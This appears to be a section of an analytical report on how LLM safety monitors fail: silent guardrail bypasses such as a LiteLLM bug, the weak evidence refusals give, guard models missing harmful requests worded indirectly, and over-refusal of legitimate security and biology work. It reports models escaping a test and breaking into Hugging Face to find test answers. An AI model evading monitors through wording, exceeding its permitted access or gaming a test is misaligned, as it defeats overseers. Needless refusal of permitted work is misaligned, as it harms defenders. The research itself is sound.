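There are few public reports of silent bypasses, and little in them concerns refusals. One of the few cases with a known date and cause is a flaw in LiteLLM, which also led to an unnoticed pass, though it involved no refusal.

Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, reported the flaw to the vulnerability database VulDB on 23 April 2026. It affected two hooks, functions that LiteLLM runs before it forwards a request. One checked for banned keywords and the other called Azure's content safety service. Both began with a test that amounted to this:

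```
if call_type == "completion":
    scan(message)
```

The hooks scanned a request only if its type was "completion", but ordinary web requests arrived as "acompletion", so the hooks finished without scanning them. Eric-c demonstrated this by banning the word "bannedword" and sending it in a prompt, which LiteLLM forwarded to the model. Accepting both types would fix the test: `if call_type in ("completion", "acompletion"):`.

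VulDB accepted the report on 20 June, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-12797. It affects versions up to 1.82.5, but it is unclear how long the hooks had been inactive. Sources also differ on whether a fix exists. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) recommends updating to version 1.82.6 or later, whereas OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) listed no vendor fix on 21 June. The "fixed in" field in Red Hat's *Bug 2491142 (CVE-2026-12797)* (2026) was still blank two days later. OpenCVE's automatically generated advice includes disabling the keyword hook until a fix is available. This would not restore any screening, because the hook already does nothing.

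Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* describes the flaw as a "confidence/integrity-of-controls problem" in which administrators believe their checks are active when none of them runs. Red Hat gave it a preliminary severity score of 4.3 out of 10, partly because it does not let an attacker run code or steal data. That score makes sense for a general software vulnerability, but the flaw disables the entire safeguard for a company that relies on those hooks to stop harmful messages.

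In another documented case, a provider filter did block a monitor, but the failure was obvious. In *bug*, a report on NeMo Guardrails' issue tracker, Rohit036 (2025) described using GPT-4o on Azure to label user messages "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". Azure's filter blocked the safety check itself because it detected a supposed jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules), although it rated the prompt "safe" for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Rohit036 noticed because the block raised a 400 error. A maintainer marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one, so Rohit036 was probably not the first to have the problem. An exception handler like the one in the marketplace example would have turned the same block into a pass, and there might have been no report.

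Excessive blocking also gets attention. In *bug*, another report on the same tracker, venki-lfc complained that a content safety check was blocking even "Hi!". But when a check fails silently, senders get what they wanted and the software reports no error. If the buyer complains about the seller's threat, the marketplace will probably conclude that the monitor misjudged it, especially if the database contains a risk of 0. Even a company that finds the real cause has little incentive to announce that its safety checks weren't running. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that silent bypasses are rare.

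### The maintainers' case for failing open

Maintainers often choose to fail open because they are worried about outages. Each safety check is another service that has to work before a user's request can go through. If the marketplace's own systems work 99.9% of the time and the monitor works 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent, a marketplace that fails closed can process messages only 99.4% of the time. Google Cloud's platform continues without Model Armor when the connection to it fails, and Google Cloud gives high availability as the reason.

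tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on a software blog, describes what can happen otherwise. A guardrail timed out, a generic exception handler caught the timeout, and the handler returned a refusal to the user. The main model was working throughout. The post blames an engineer who had made the guardrail fail closed but "never thought of it as a decision". This is the marketplace's exception-handling error in reverse, since neither developer had decided what should happen when the check failed.

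*Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (2026), from the same blog, tianpan.co, proposes making that decision separately for each check. According to the post, a filter that removes obvious personal data can probably fail open, provided it logs the failure and retries later. A jailbreak detector should probably fail closed if it protects a system that can issue refunds or send emails. The post recommends writing the choice into the code with a comment explaining it.

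penserai's maintainers accept part of this argument. They support failing open where a missed action would cost more than a security bypass, such as when an advisory check on an internal process must not stall because an outside provider is down. They still fail closed by default, because an operator who turns on a safety check presumably expects it to run before anything goes through.

The argument from availability is much weaker for refusals, which affect only particular messages. If the monitor refuses 200 of the marketplace's 100,000 daily messages, delivering those 200 barely improves the service, and many of them may be threats or scams. Yet the same default can cover both outages and refusals. LiteLLM's judge passes content after either a failed call or an unreadable answer, and OpenAI's `raise_guardrail_errors` applies to execution failures in general. An operator who wants to deliver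 messages during an outage but stop those the monitor refuses may have to write separate code to distinguish refusals from outages.

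## How much does a refusal reveal about the content?

A refusal is evidence that a message is harmful only if the monitor refuses harmful messages more often than harmless ones. Even then, most of the messages it refuses may be harmless, because the marketplace's users send 99 harmless messages for every harmful one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, accounts for both the refusal rates and the proportion of messages that are harmful.

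### Bayes' rule for refusals

In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of harm after a refusal = prior odds of harm × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the monitor responds, that a message is harmful. The marketplace's 100,000 daily messages include 1,000 harmful ones, so the prior odds are 1,000 to 99,000, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful messages that the monitor refuses, divided by the share of harmless messages that it refuses (its false refusal rate). If the ratio is 1, a refusal doesn't change the odds that a message is harmful.

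If the monitor refuses 98.1% of harmful messages and 12.2% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is about 8, so a refusal raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to about 8:99. In a day with 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the monitor would refuse 981 harmful messages and 12,078 harmless ones, so only 7.5% of the messages it refused would be harmful.

If the false refusal rate is 0.1% instead, the monitor refuses the same 981 harmful messages but only 99 harmless ones, so 981 of 1,080 refusals, or 91%, are of harmful messages. The likelihood ratio rises from 8 to 981. When harm is rare, the false refusal rate largely determines how much a refusal reveals.

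The prior odds matter too. If half the files that reach a security team's monitor are malicious, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a likelihood ratio of 8 means a refused file is 89% likely to be malicious.

These inputs come from different models and tasks, so the results only illustrate the method. The 98.1% comes from Karne, whose target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, refused 635 of 647 bluntly worded harmful requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, reports the 12.2% refusal rate for legitimate requests from a student cyber defence competition. The 0.1% is a low rate for comparison.

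The 98.1% probably overstates how often a monitor would refuse, because Gemma had to answer the requests and a monitor only has to classify them. Karne's preparations for the experiment give a rough idea of the difference. Claude Opus 5 had to rewrite 714 harmful requests to be more or less blunt, with a prompt explaining that this was safety research, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over when it refused. Refusals ruled out only 29 requests (4%), most of them about biology. If a monitor refused 4% of harmful messages and 0.1% of harmless ones, it would refuse about 41 harmful and 99 harmless messages a day, so 29% of refused messages would be harmful. It would still give a verdict on the other 959 harmful messages.

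### Refusals track explicit wording

In Karne's experiment, Gemma answered 12 requests when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct but neutral, and 340 when it was indirect. Qwen3-32B followed the same pattern, answering 27, 114 and 482 requests in the same order. The requests come from three public benchmarks and cover violence, fraud, drugs, harassment and other harms.

An indirect request might just be a milder request, in which case Gemma was right to answer it. To test this, Karne graded each answer against the original request instead of the wording that Gemma saw. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who checked a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

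Guard models have much the same weakness. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, then ran the guard on the harmful requests. The table shows the results for indirect wording, except in the last column, which covers all 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording.

| Guard model | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
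|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

The guards caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Loosening the thresholds narrowed the gap, but the ratio still averaged 1.7 when the guards flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. The 1.1 ratio, for gpt-oss-safeguard, may slightly understate the gap. With direct wording its ratio was 2.0, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next.

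To find out why the guards behave this way, Karne altered the internal activations of Qwen3Guard. Karne first measured bluntness as the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of a request. Adding this difference to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A difference computed from harmless prompts alone raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The guard apparently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne considers this consistent with the other results but not proof, since it covers one guard and one kind of intervention.

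If the marketplace's monitor works similarly, a refusal is mainly evidence that a message is explicit. The seller's open threat would probably trigger a refusal, and the buyer's complaint quoting that threat might too, but a veiled threat might not.

The lack of a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a message is safe. The next table shows the same calculation for two extremes, one in which all harmful messages are as blunt as Karne's blunt requests and one in which all are as indirect as Karne's indirect requests.

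| Wording of harmful messages | Share of harmful messages refused | False refusal rate | Refusals a day | Harmful share of refused messages | Harmful share of all other messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 98.1% | 12.2% | 13,059 | 7.5% | 0.02% |
| Blunt | 98.1% | 0.1% | 1,080 | 91% | 0.02% |
| Indirect | 47.4% | 12.2% | 12,552 | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Indirect | 47.4% | 0.1% | 573 | 83% | 0.5% |

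If the harmful messages are blunt, a message that the monitor does not refuse is very unlikely to be harmful. If they are indirect, the chance that such a message is harmful falls only from 1% to about 0.5%. The monitor normally returns a verdict on messages it does not refuse, which should help, but the guards' verdicts were least reliable on the requests that Gemma did not refuse.

The 47.4% is a rough figure. Karne tried each request eight times and counted it as answered if even one response gave usable help, so a single attempt would end in a refusal more often than that. On the other hand, the marketplace's harmful messages are mostly scams and harassment, and Gemma answered 69% of the indirect requests about fraud and other non-violent crime, the highest share of any category.

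### Why two refusals may be worth little more than one

The marketplace could send a refused message to a second model and treat another refusal as further evidence. If both models have a likelihood ratio of 8, multiplying the prior odds by 8 twice gives a 40% chance of harm after two refusals, compared with 7.5% after one. This multiplication is valid only if the models' mistakes are independent. If both refuse a harmless message because of the same violent word, the second refusal provides no further evidence.

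Karne's experiment compared every pair of seven of its monitors (the four guard models and three monitors that read Gemma's activations). In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Combining monitors also helped little once Karne held the combination to the same 1% false-alarm rate. When a request was flagged if either of two monitors flagged it, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests, while the best single guard missed 153. All seven together missed 184, because each had to flag fewer requests to keep the total number of false alarms down. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single guard for only one pair, which missed 133.

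These results concern harmful requests that several monitors miss. They do not measure how often several models refuse the same harmless message. Frequent overlap of that kind would make a second refusal redundant. But if the models all tend to react to explicit wording, they probably share many false refusals too.

### Training a guard to look past wording

Training can make a guard's verdict depend less on how a request is worded. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Before training, it caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Training on the requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%.

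The second version also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, up from under 1%, because all the deliberately indirect examples in its training data were harmful. Karne then added harmless prompts in the same three wordings. The guard still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests and flagged only 1.1% of the indirect harmless ones.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, that improvement from 24% to 89% raises the likelihood ratio of a flag from 24 to 89. On the marketplace, the chance that a flagged message is harmful would rise from 20% to 47%, assuming that the harmful messages resemble the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

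The retrained guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions with violent vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process, compared with 0.4% before any training. Karne reduced this to 4.8% by adding harmless prompts with such vocabulary in all three wordings and penalizing changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. These measures also lowered the share of harmful requests using persuasion that the guard caught, from 36% to 23%.

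A more obvious remedy, training the guard on harmless requests that look harmful, backfired. Researchers have published sets of these requests, which developers can use to reduce a guard's false alarms. When Karne added 1,350 of them to the training on original wording, the guard caught only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Many of the added examples were also indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

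A company can retrain its own guard model in this way, but not a provider's filter. If the marketplace uses a hosted model, that model's refusals will keep depending on wording until the provider changes something. Karne's requests were all single messages in English, so the gains may not carry over to long disputes or other languages.

### Refusals that come from the monitor's own prompt

The calculations so far apply when something in the message triggers the refusal. A `reasoning_extraction` refusal from Anthropic usually has a different cause, such as a prompt that asks the monitor to include a "reasoning" field in its output. The marketplace sends the same prompt with every message, so if the prompt alone triggers the refusal, harmful and harmless messages are equally likely to be refused. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a refused message has the same 1% chance of being harmful as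 any other.

Counting these refusals with the rest can make a refusal much weaker evidence of harm. The monitor with a false refusal rate of 0.1% refuses 1,080 messages a day, 91% of them harmful. Suppose a developer adds a reasoning field that causes the monitor to refuse a random 5% of the remaining messages. The total rises to about 6,026 refusals a day, and only 982 of those messages, or 16%, are harmful. If the software records the category of each refusal, the marketplace can set aside the `reasoning_extraction` refusals, and the others are as informative as before.

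The other categories also reflect the provider's concerns, which may differ from the marketplace's. An ad for graphics cards for training language models could conceivably trigger a `frontier_llm` refusal, because Anthropic restricts the use of its models to develop competing ones. Even if the classifier applied that rule correctly, the refusal would not be evidence of a scam or a threat.

### What Anthropic's billing suggests about false refusals

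Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of how often its classifiers refuse harmless requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only if its category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`. It does not charge for such refusals in `cyber` or `general_harms`, or for those without a category. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic applies it to the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives".

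This suggests that false positives are more common in `cyber`, and some users' reports are consistent with this. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, collects complaints from security researchers after the launch of Claude Fable in June. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that the model refused even to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche suspected that it was reacting to keywords. These are anecdotes from the model's first days, and Anthropic has released newer versions since.

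The billing rule is still weak evidence about any category's likelihood ratio, because a category can have few false positives but a high rate of them. One category might have 40 mistaken refusals out of 100, and another 1,000 out of 100,000. The first has far fewer false positives, but 40% of its refusals are wrong, compared with 1% in the second.

Anthropic also uses its own policies to decide what counts as a false positive. When a monitor's prompt asks for the model's internal reasoning, a `reasoning_extraction` refusal is correct by that standard even if the message being checked is a question about postage. Refusals in this category can therefore include few false positives and still reveal nothing about the marketplace's messages.

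To find out how much a refusal in a category such as `general_harms` reveals, the marketplace could have people read a random sample of the messages refused in that category. The share of harmful messages in the sample estimates the probability that a refused message in that category is harmful, so the marketplace doesn't need to calculate a likelihood ratio first.

### The same material, different refusal rates

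Such an estimate holds only for the monitor it was measured on. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find software vulnerabilities, recorded how often the provider's safety system blocked each agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was blocked at least once in 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 42 of 99 runs with Claude Opus 5. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, was never blocked in 276 runs with two GPT models and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

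All the agents worked on the same benchmark, so the material can hardly explain a difference between 42% and zero. The provider's filters probably explain much of it, but the agent software and the customer's level of authorisation may also have contributed. Because the two Claude models differed, if the marketplace switches to a newer model from the same provider, it should measure again how many of the new model's refusals are to harmful messages.

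Even closely related models can respond differently to the same task. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* describes tests of AI models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. One model refused a task because it had no credentials, while a version of the same model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out. Booz Allen inferred that guardrails belong to a configuration, not to a model, and that a refusal in one setting predicts nothing about another. The second inference is a strong one to draw from one pair of models, but the example does show that a refusal may reflect a model's apparent permissions more than the danger of the material.

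### Using refusals to detect problems

Some methods use refusals as a detector on purpose. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) presents a defence that uses a chatbot's own refusals to recognise jailbreaks. It defines a prompt's refusal loss as one minus the probability that the chatbot refuses it, and estimates this by sampling several answers and counting the refusals. The defence then works in two steps:

1. If the chatbot refuses in most of the samples, the defence rejects the prompt.
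2. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient of the refusal loss, meaning how sharply the loss changes when the prompt's numerical representation shifts slightly. Jailbreaks tend to have steeper gradients than harmless prompts, so the defence rejects prompts whose gradient is above a threshold.

In tests with six kinds of jailbreak on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, both now very old, *Gradient Cuff* outperformed earlier defences and still let the chatbots handle harmless prompts well. Running a monitor several times on the same message could also make its refusals more informative. A message that it refuses eight times out of eight is probably more suspicious than one it refuses once. This works only if the result varies between attempts, so it would not help with a filter that always blocks the same text.

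Another defence from 2024, backtranslation, starts from the chatbot's answer. A language model guesses what request could have led to that answer, and the defence sends that guess to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses the guess, the defence also refuses the original request. This may partly avoid the problem with indirect wording, because an answer often makes the aim of a request clearer than the request did. However, backtranslation needs an answer, and the messages between buyers and sellers do not come with one.

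In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike published *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, which presents "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", the idea that triggering a guardrail meant to stop a model from helping attackers can point defenders to a problem they can act on. For example, if a model reviewing a program declines to continue at one particular function, that function may contain something an attacker could exploit.

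Refusals can help a security team decide where to look first even if most of them are false alarms. In the marketplace calculation with a 12.2% false refusal rate, reading all 13,059 refused messages would turn up 981 harmful ones, compared with about 131 in the same number of messages chosen at random. A refusal is much less useful as proof of harm, since more than nine in ten of the refused messages would be harmless.

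*MobileCybench* gives limited support to the idea that a refusal is evidence about the content. Some of the blocks on Claude Code interrupted the agent while it was building an exploit, so it may have been close to a real flaw. But the benchmark counts interrupted attempts as failures and does not estimate how many would have succeeded, so it is unclear whether blocks are more common near real flaws. The GPT and GLM agents were never blocked, so refusals would have provided no signal for them.

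CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in showing that refusals are useful. Its *Project QuiltWorks* describes an industry coalition, led by the company, that uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find vulnerabilities, and refusals by those models could be an obstacle for CrowdStrike's customers. The company's own experience is also a reason for caution. Its *Beyond the Model*, from July 2026, reports that most of the vulnerabilities its frontier models found were theoretical, unreachable or impossible to reproduce. Those findings at least described specific flaws that someone could check, whereas a refusal may not identify any flaw.

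## What do wrongful refusals cost monitors and investigators?

CrowdStrike treats a refusal as a sign that something is worth examining, but someone still has to examine it. In July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to analyse the records of a break-in, and the hosted models they tried first refused to help.

This refusal was wrongful because the task was legitimate. A false refusal rate would not count it, because that rate covers only harmless items and the records were full of real attack code.

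### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. During the test, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

A language model helped to catch the intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company uses a model to separate real attacks from daily noise in its security alerts, and that the pattern across several alerts exposed the intrusion. No refusal seems to have interfered at this stage, but detection had other faults. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises a longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July, several tools had produced warnings, but these were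 not rated severe enough, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way.

The investigators then had to establish what the attackers had read, changed and stolen. They sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial interfaces. The logs contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels used to control the attack, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face says this happened because the filters cannot tell a defender from an attacker.

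Hugging Face did not name the models in its first statement, but the later timeline identified them as Claude Opus and Fable. According to noze's summary, their guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. The security newsletter tl;dr sec pointed out that the timeline does not mention anyone trying OpenAI's models. The case is therefore firm evidence only about Anthropic's models, although the first statement refers to "providers" in the plural.

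The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. The investigators ran the model on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

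Without a model, the investigators could have lost time and, if they had settled for a simple search of the logs, overlooked many passwords and keys that needed replacing. The attackers had split up, encrypted and compressed much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators recovered once they had reproduced the encryption key.

It is less clear how much harm the refusals themselves did. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face's statement mentions no delay. It appeared three days after the attack ended and already included results from the log analysis, so the blocked requests can't have held up the investigation for long. They probably did not prolong the break-in either. According to timeline extracts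 in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the team retrieved the attackers' own logs, which it used for the reconstruction, while it was working to stop the intrusion, so most of the analysis probably came afterwards.

A refusal would do more harm to a company that needed the analysis to stop an attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or a provider that flags their account. Most companies would also find it harder than Hugging Face did to switch models because, as Bianco points out, hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business.

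Forlini's article says GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face mentions it only in the investigation and does not name the model that sorts its alerts. The difference between detection and investigation matters because the investigators could see that their requests had failed and tried something else. If a filter had blocked the calls that sort the alerts, and the software had recorded those alerts as harmless, nobody would have known to look for another model, and the attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

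### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

Campbell and colleagues studied how often defenders run into refusals, using 2,390 exchanges with language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so every refusal was wrongful. The 12.2% false refusal rate cited above comes from this study.

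Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues then compared prompts that contained any of 11 words common in attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", with prompts that contained none. They did the same for signs of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

| Prompts | Share refused |
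|---|---|
| No attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| No sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| Sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Attack vocabulary, no sign of authorisation | 28.7% |
| Attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% |

The models were probably reacting to more than single words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them by how often they ranked a refused prompt above an answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier given only whether the prompt contained attack words or signs of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Replacing "payload" with a milder word may therefore do little to prevent a refusal if the rest of the prompt still resembles a request for an attack.

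The result on authorisation is the most surprising, but also one of the less secure. Students may have explained themselves more often when their requests sounded dangerous, so the danger could account for some of the refusals. To test this, Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which supports their reading. But they describe rewording prompts that the models had refused, and the models might have answered some of those on a second attempt without any change. The paper does not report resending the original prompts for comparison.

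Refusal rates also differed by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis. This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience, but Hugging Face submitted the attack itself, while the study's log analysis category contained fairly bland questions. The study sorted prompts by keyword and put each one in the first category that matched, with log analysis last on the list, so a prompt about logs that also mentioned malware, a breach or a password would have landed in another category.

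The percentages are approximate. A program identified refusals by searching the responses for set phrases, and it counted evasive or watered-down answers as well as outright refusals. Scale Labs, which published the study, however, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only. The phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware could also contain. Such false matches would inflate the rates for malware analysis and for prompts with attack vocabulary more than the other rates.

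Three of the authors also labelled 200 responses by hand. They found refusals in 35% of them, while the program found refusals in 50%, so the paper treats its rates as upper bounds. The overall rate may not be an upper bound, however. The program found refusals in only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the sample must have contained unusually many refusals. The published agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 responses the program marked as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates hold for the full dataset, the mistakes nearly cancel out, and the true rate is still about 12%.

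It's unclear whether the refusals hurt the students. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been the most direct evidence of harm, but they don't report the result. Students who were refused could rephrase the question or do the work by hand.

An automated system may have no such option. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent whose request is refused could fail silently and report its task as complete. Developers also tend to include a statement in such agents' instructions that the agent has permission to analyse threats, and the competition results suggest that this could make refusals more likely. The same applies to monitors, so a developer who adds "you are an authorised safety classifier" to a prompt should test whether the sentence helps.

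### What newer models refuse

Some newer models refuse far fewer harmless security requests. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that on HackerBench, the company's internal set of hacking exercises, Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.0% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. However, xAI designed the test and makes one of the models. The card also does not describe the harmless tasks, which may contain much less real attack material than Hugging Face's logs did.

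Whether a model refuses can depend more on the setting than on the model. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models on several kinds of security task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time on one kind and never on another. When it refused, it cited American computer crime law and the web address, which it took to be a real production website's. GPT-5.2 gave the same reasons. Refusing to attack what looks like a live website may well be correct, so these are not false refusal rates. But they suggest that a detail such as a web address can determine whether a monitor answers.

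Claude Fable 5 went in the other direction when it came out in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators found that it refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The filter also reacted to harmless material. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question soon received a normal answer, so Anthropic had evidently changed something.

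These figures describe the launch version of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but refusal rates in later models have not moved steadily in one direction. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) asked models to make choices in short scenarios. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of them. Opus 5.5 refused 33% of calls with human scenarios and 70% of calls with AI-specific scenarios, such as those involving computing power or energy. The researchers excluded Opus 5.5 from their analysis. They suspect that the wording triggered the refusals, but they could not investigate because the filter gave no reason. An operator who upgrades a monitor could lose verdicts in the same way.

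### Biology, hate speech and child protection

A model that rarely refuses security questions can still refuse other harmless work. *RefusalBench* measures how models respond to prompts about biological research. It includes 47 harmless prompts, each tried five times, and a set of clearly dangerous ones. Nine models refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. The table gives the resulting likelihood ratios.

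| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Clearly dangerous prompts refused | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 100% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 96% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 100% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 100% | 1.1 |

Suppose a research platform used these models to screen submissions, and 1% of the submissions were dangerous. A submission that Grok 4.20 refused would have about a 25% chance of being dangerous, while one that Kimi K2.6 refused would have only a 1.1% chance. Kimi would also refuse nine in ten harmless submissions, and a person would have to read most of them. As with Gemma's refusals, these rates probably overstate how often a monitor would refuse.

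Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of harmless biology prompts here but 0.0% of harmless security tasks in xAI's test. GPT-5.5 refused 58% and 1.1%, respectively. The tests differ in design, so subject may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low refusal rate in one subject is a poor reason to use a model as a monitor in another.

In hate-speech moderation, unlike in biology, the refused material is often what the monitor is meant to find. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini left gaps in this kind of content when they refused to judge some of the posts and memes in the studies described earlier.

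Harmless medical text can also go unjudged, as some of the COVID-19 passages in *JudgeSense* did. That left a gap in a research dataset, but a hospital that relied on a monitor to check the safety of advice to patients would have more at stake.

Child protection is harder to assess because the usual measure does not count wrongful refusals. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with none of the harmful or borderline prompts in its child-safety test. A model could achieve the same result by refusing everything, including a moderator's request to classify a suspected grooming message. xAI says it pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones to guard against excessive refusal, but gives no refusal rate for the harmless ones.

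### The dispute over filters that block defenders

Bianco calls the time and effort that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to decode a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand. Attackers can avoid this penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse or by removing the safety training from an open-weight model. Bianco accepts that the penalty was once worth tolerating because hosted models were so much better than the alternatives, but as open-weight models catch up, defenders get less benefit from working under the same restrictions. He recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have a replacement ready.

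Anthropic's description of the safeguards on Fable 5 explains why they block some legitimate security work. Professional security tests and crimes can both involve developing exploits and breaking into systems. They differ in who does the work and with what authorisation, which a filter cannot determine from text alone. Anthropic therefore blocks requests for this kind of work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

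Anthropic does not intend to block the kind of work that Hugging Face was doing. It lists log analysis, incident response and the reverse-engineering of malware as benign, and regards any blocks on them as probable false positives. These blocks result from what it calls a safety margin, which lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Attack logs are unlikely to look very clearly safe because they contain hidden control channels and stolen data being sent out, both of which Anthropic lists as prohibited uses when someone asks for help with them.

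A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. A filter that cannot identify the sender reduces total harm by blocking a request if

p × u × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the sender is an attacker, H is the harm the attacker could do with the answer, u is the share of that harm that blocking would prevent, and C is the harm done by blocking a defender. If 1 sender in 100 is an attacker and blocking prevents all the attacker's harm, blocking is worthwhile when H is more than 99 times C. If the attacker can get nearly the same help from an open-weight model, so that blocking prevents only a tenth of that harm, H has to be more than 990 times C.

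Bianco argues mostly that u has fallen and that C is high during an attack. Anthropic also accepts that u matters. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and thinks it is beneficial to let Fable 5 find those that many other models can. By that reasoning, refusing Hugging Face achieved little, because GLM-5.2 could do the analysis. The two sides disagree more about how wide the filter's margin of error should be than about principle.

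Defenders cannot change p much by saying who they are. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", and attackers do make such claims to get around a model's safety rules. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust the claim for this reason, or that an explanation may signal that a request is sensitive. They want models to rely on authorisation that someone can audit, as ordinary security systems do. Verified-access programmes are a step towards this, and Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

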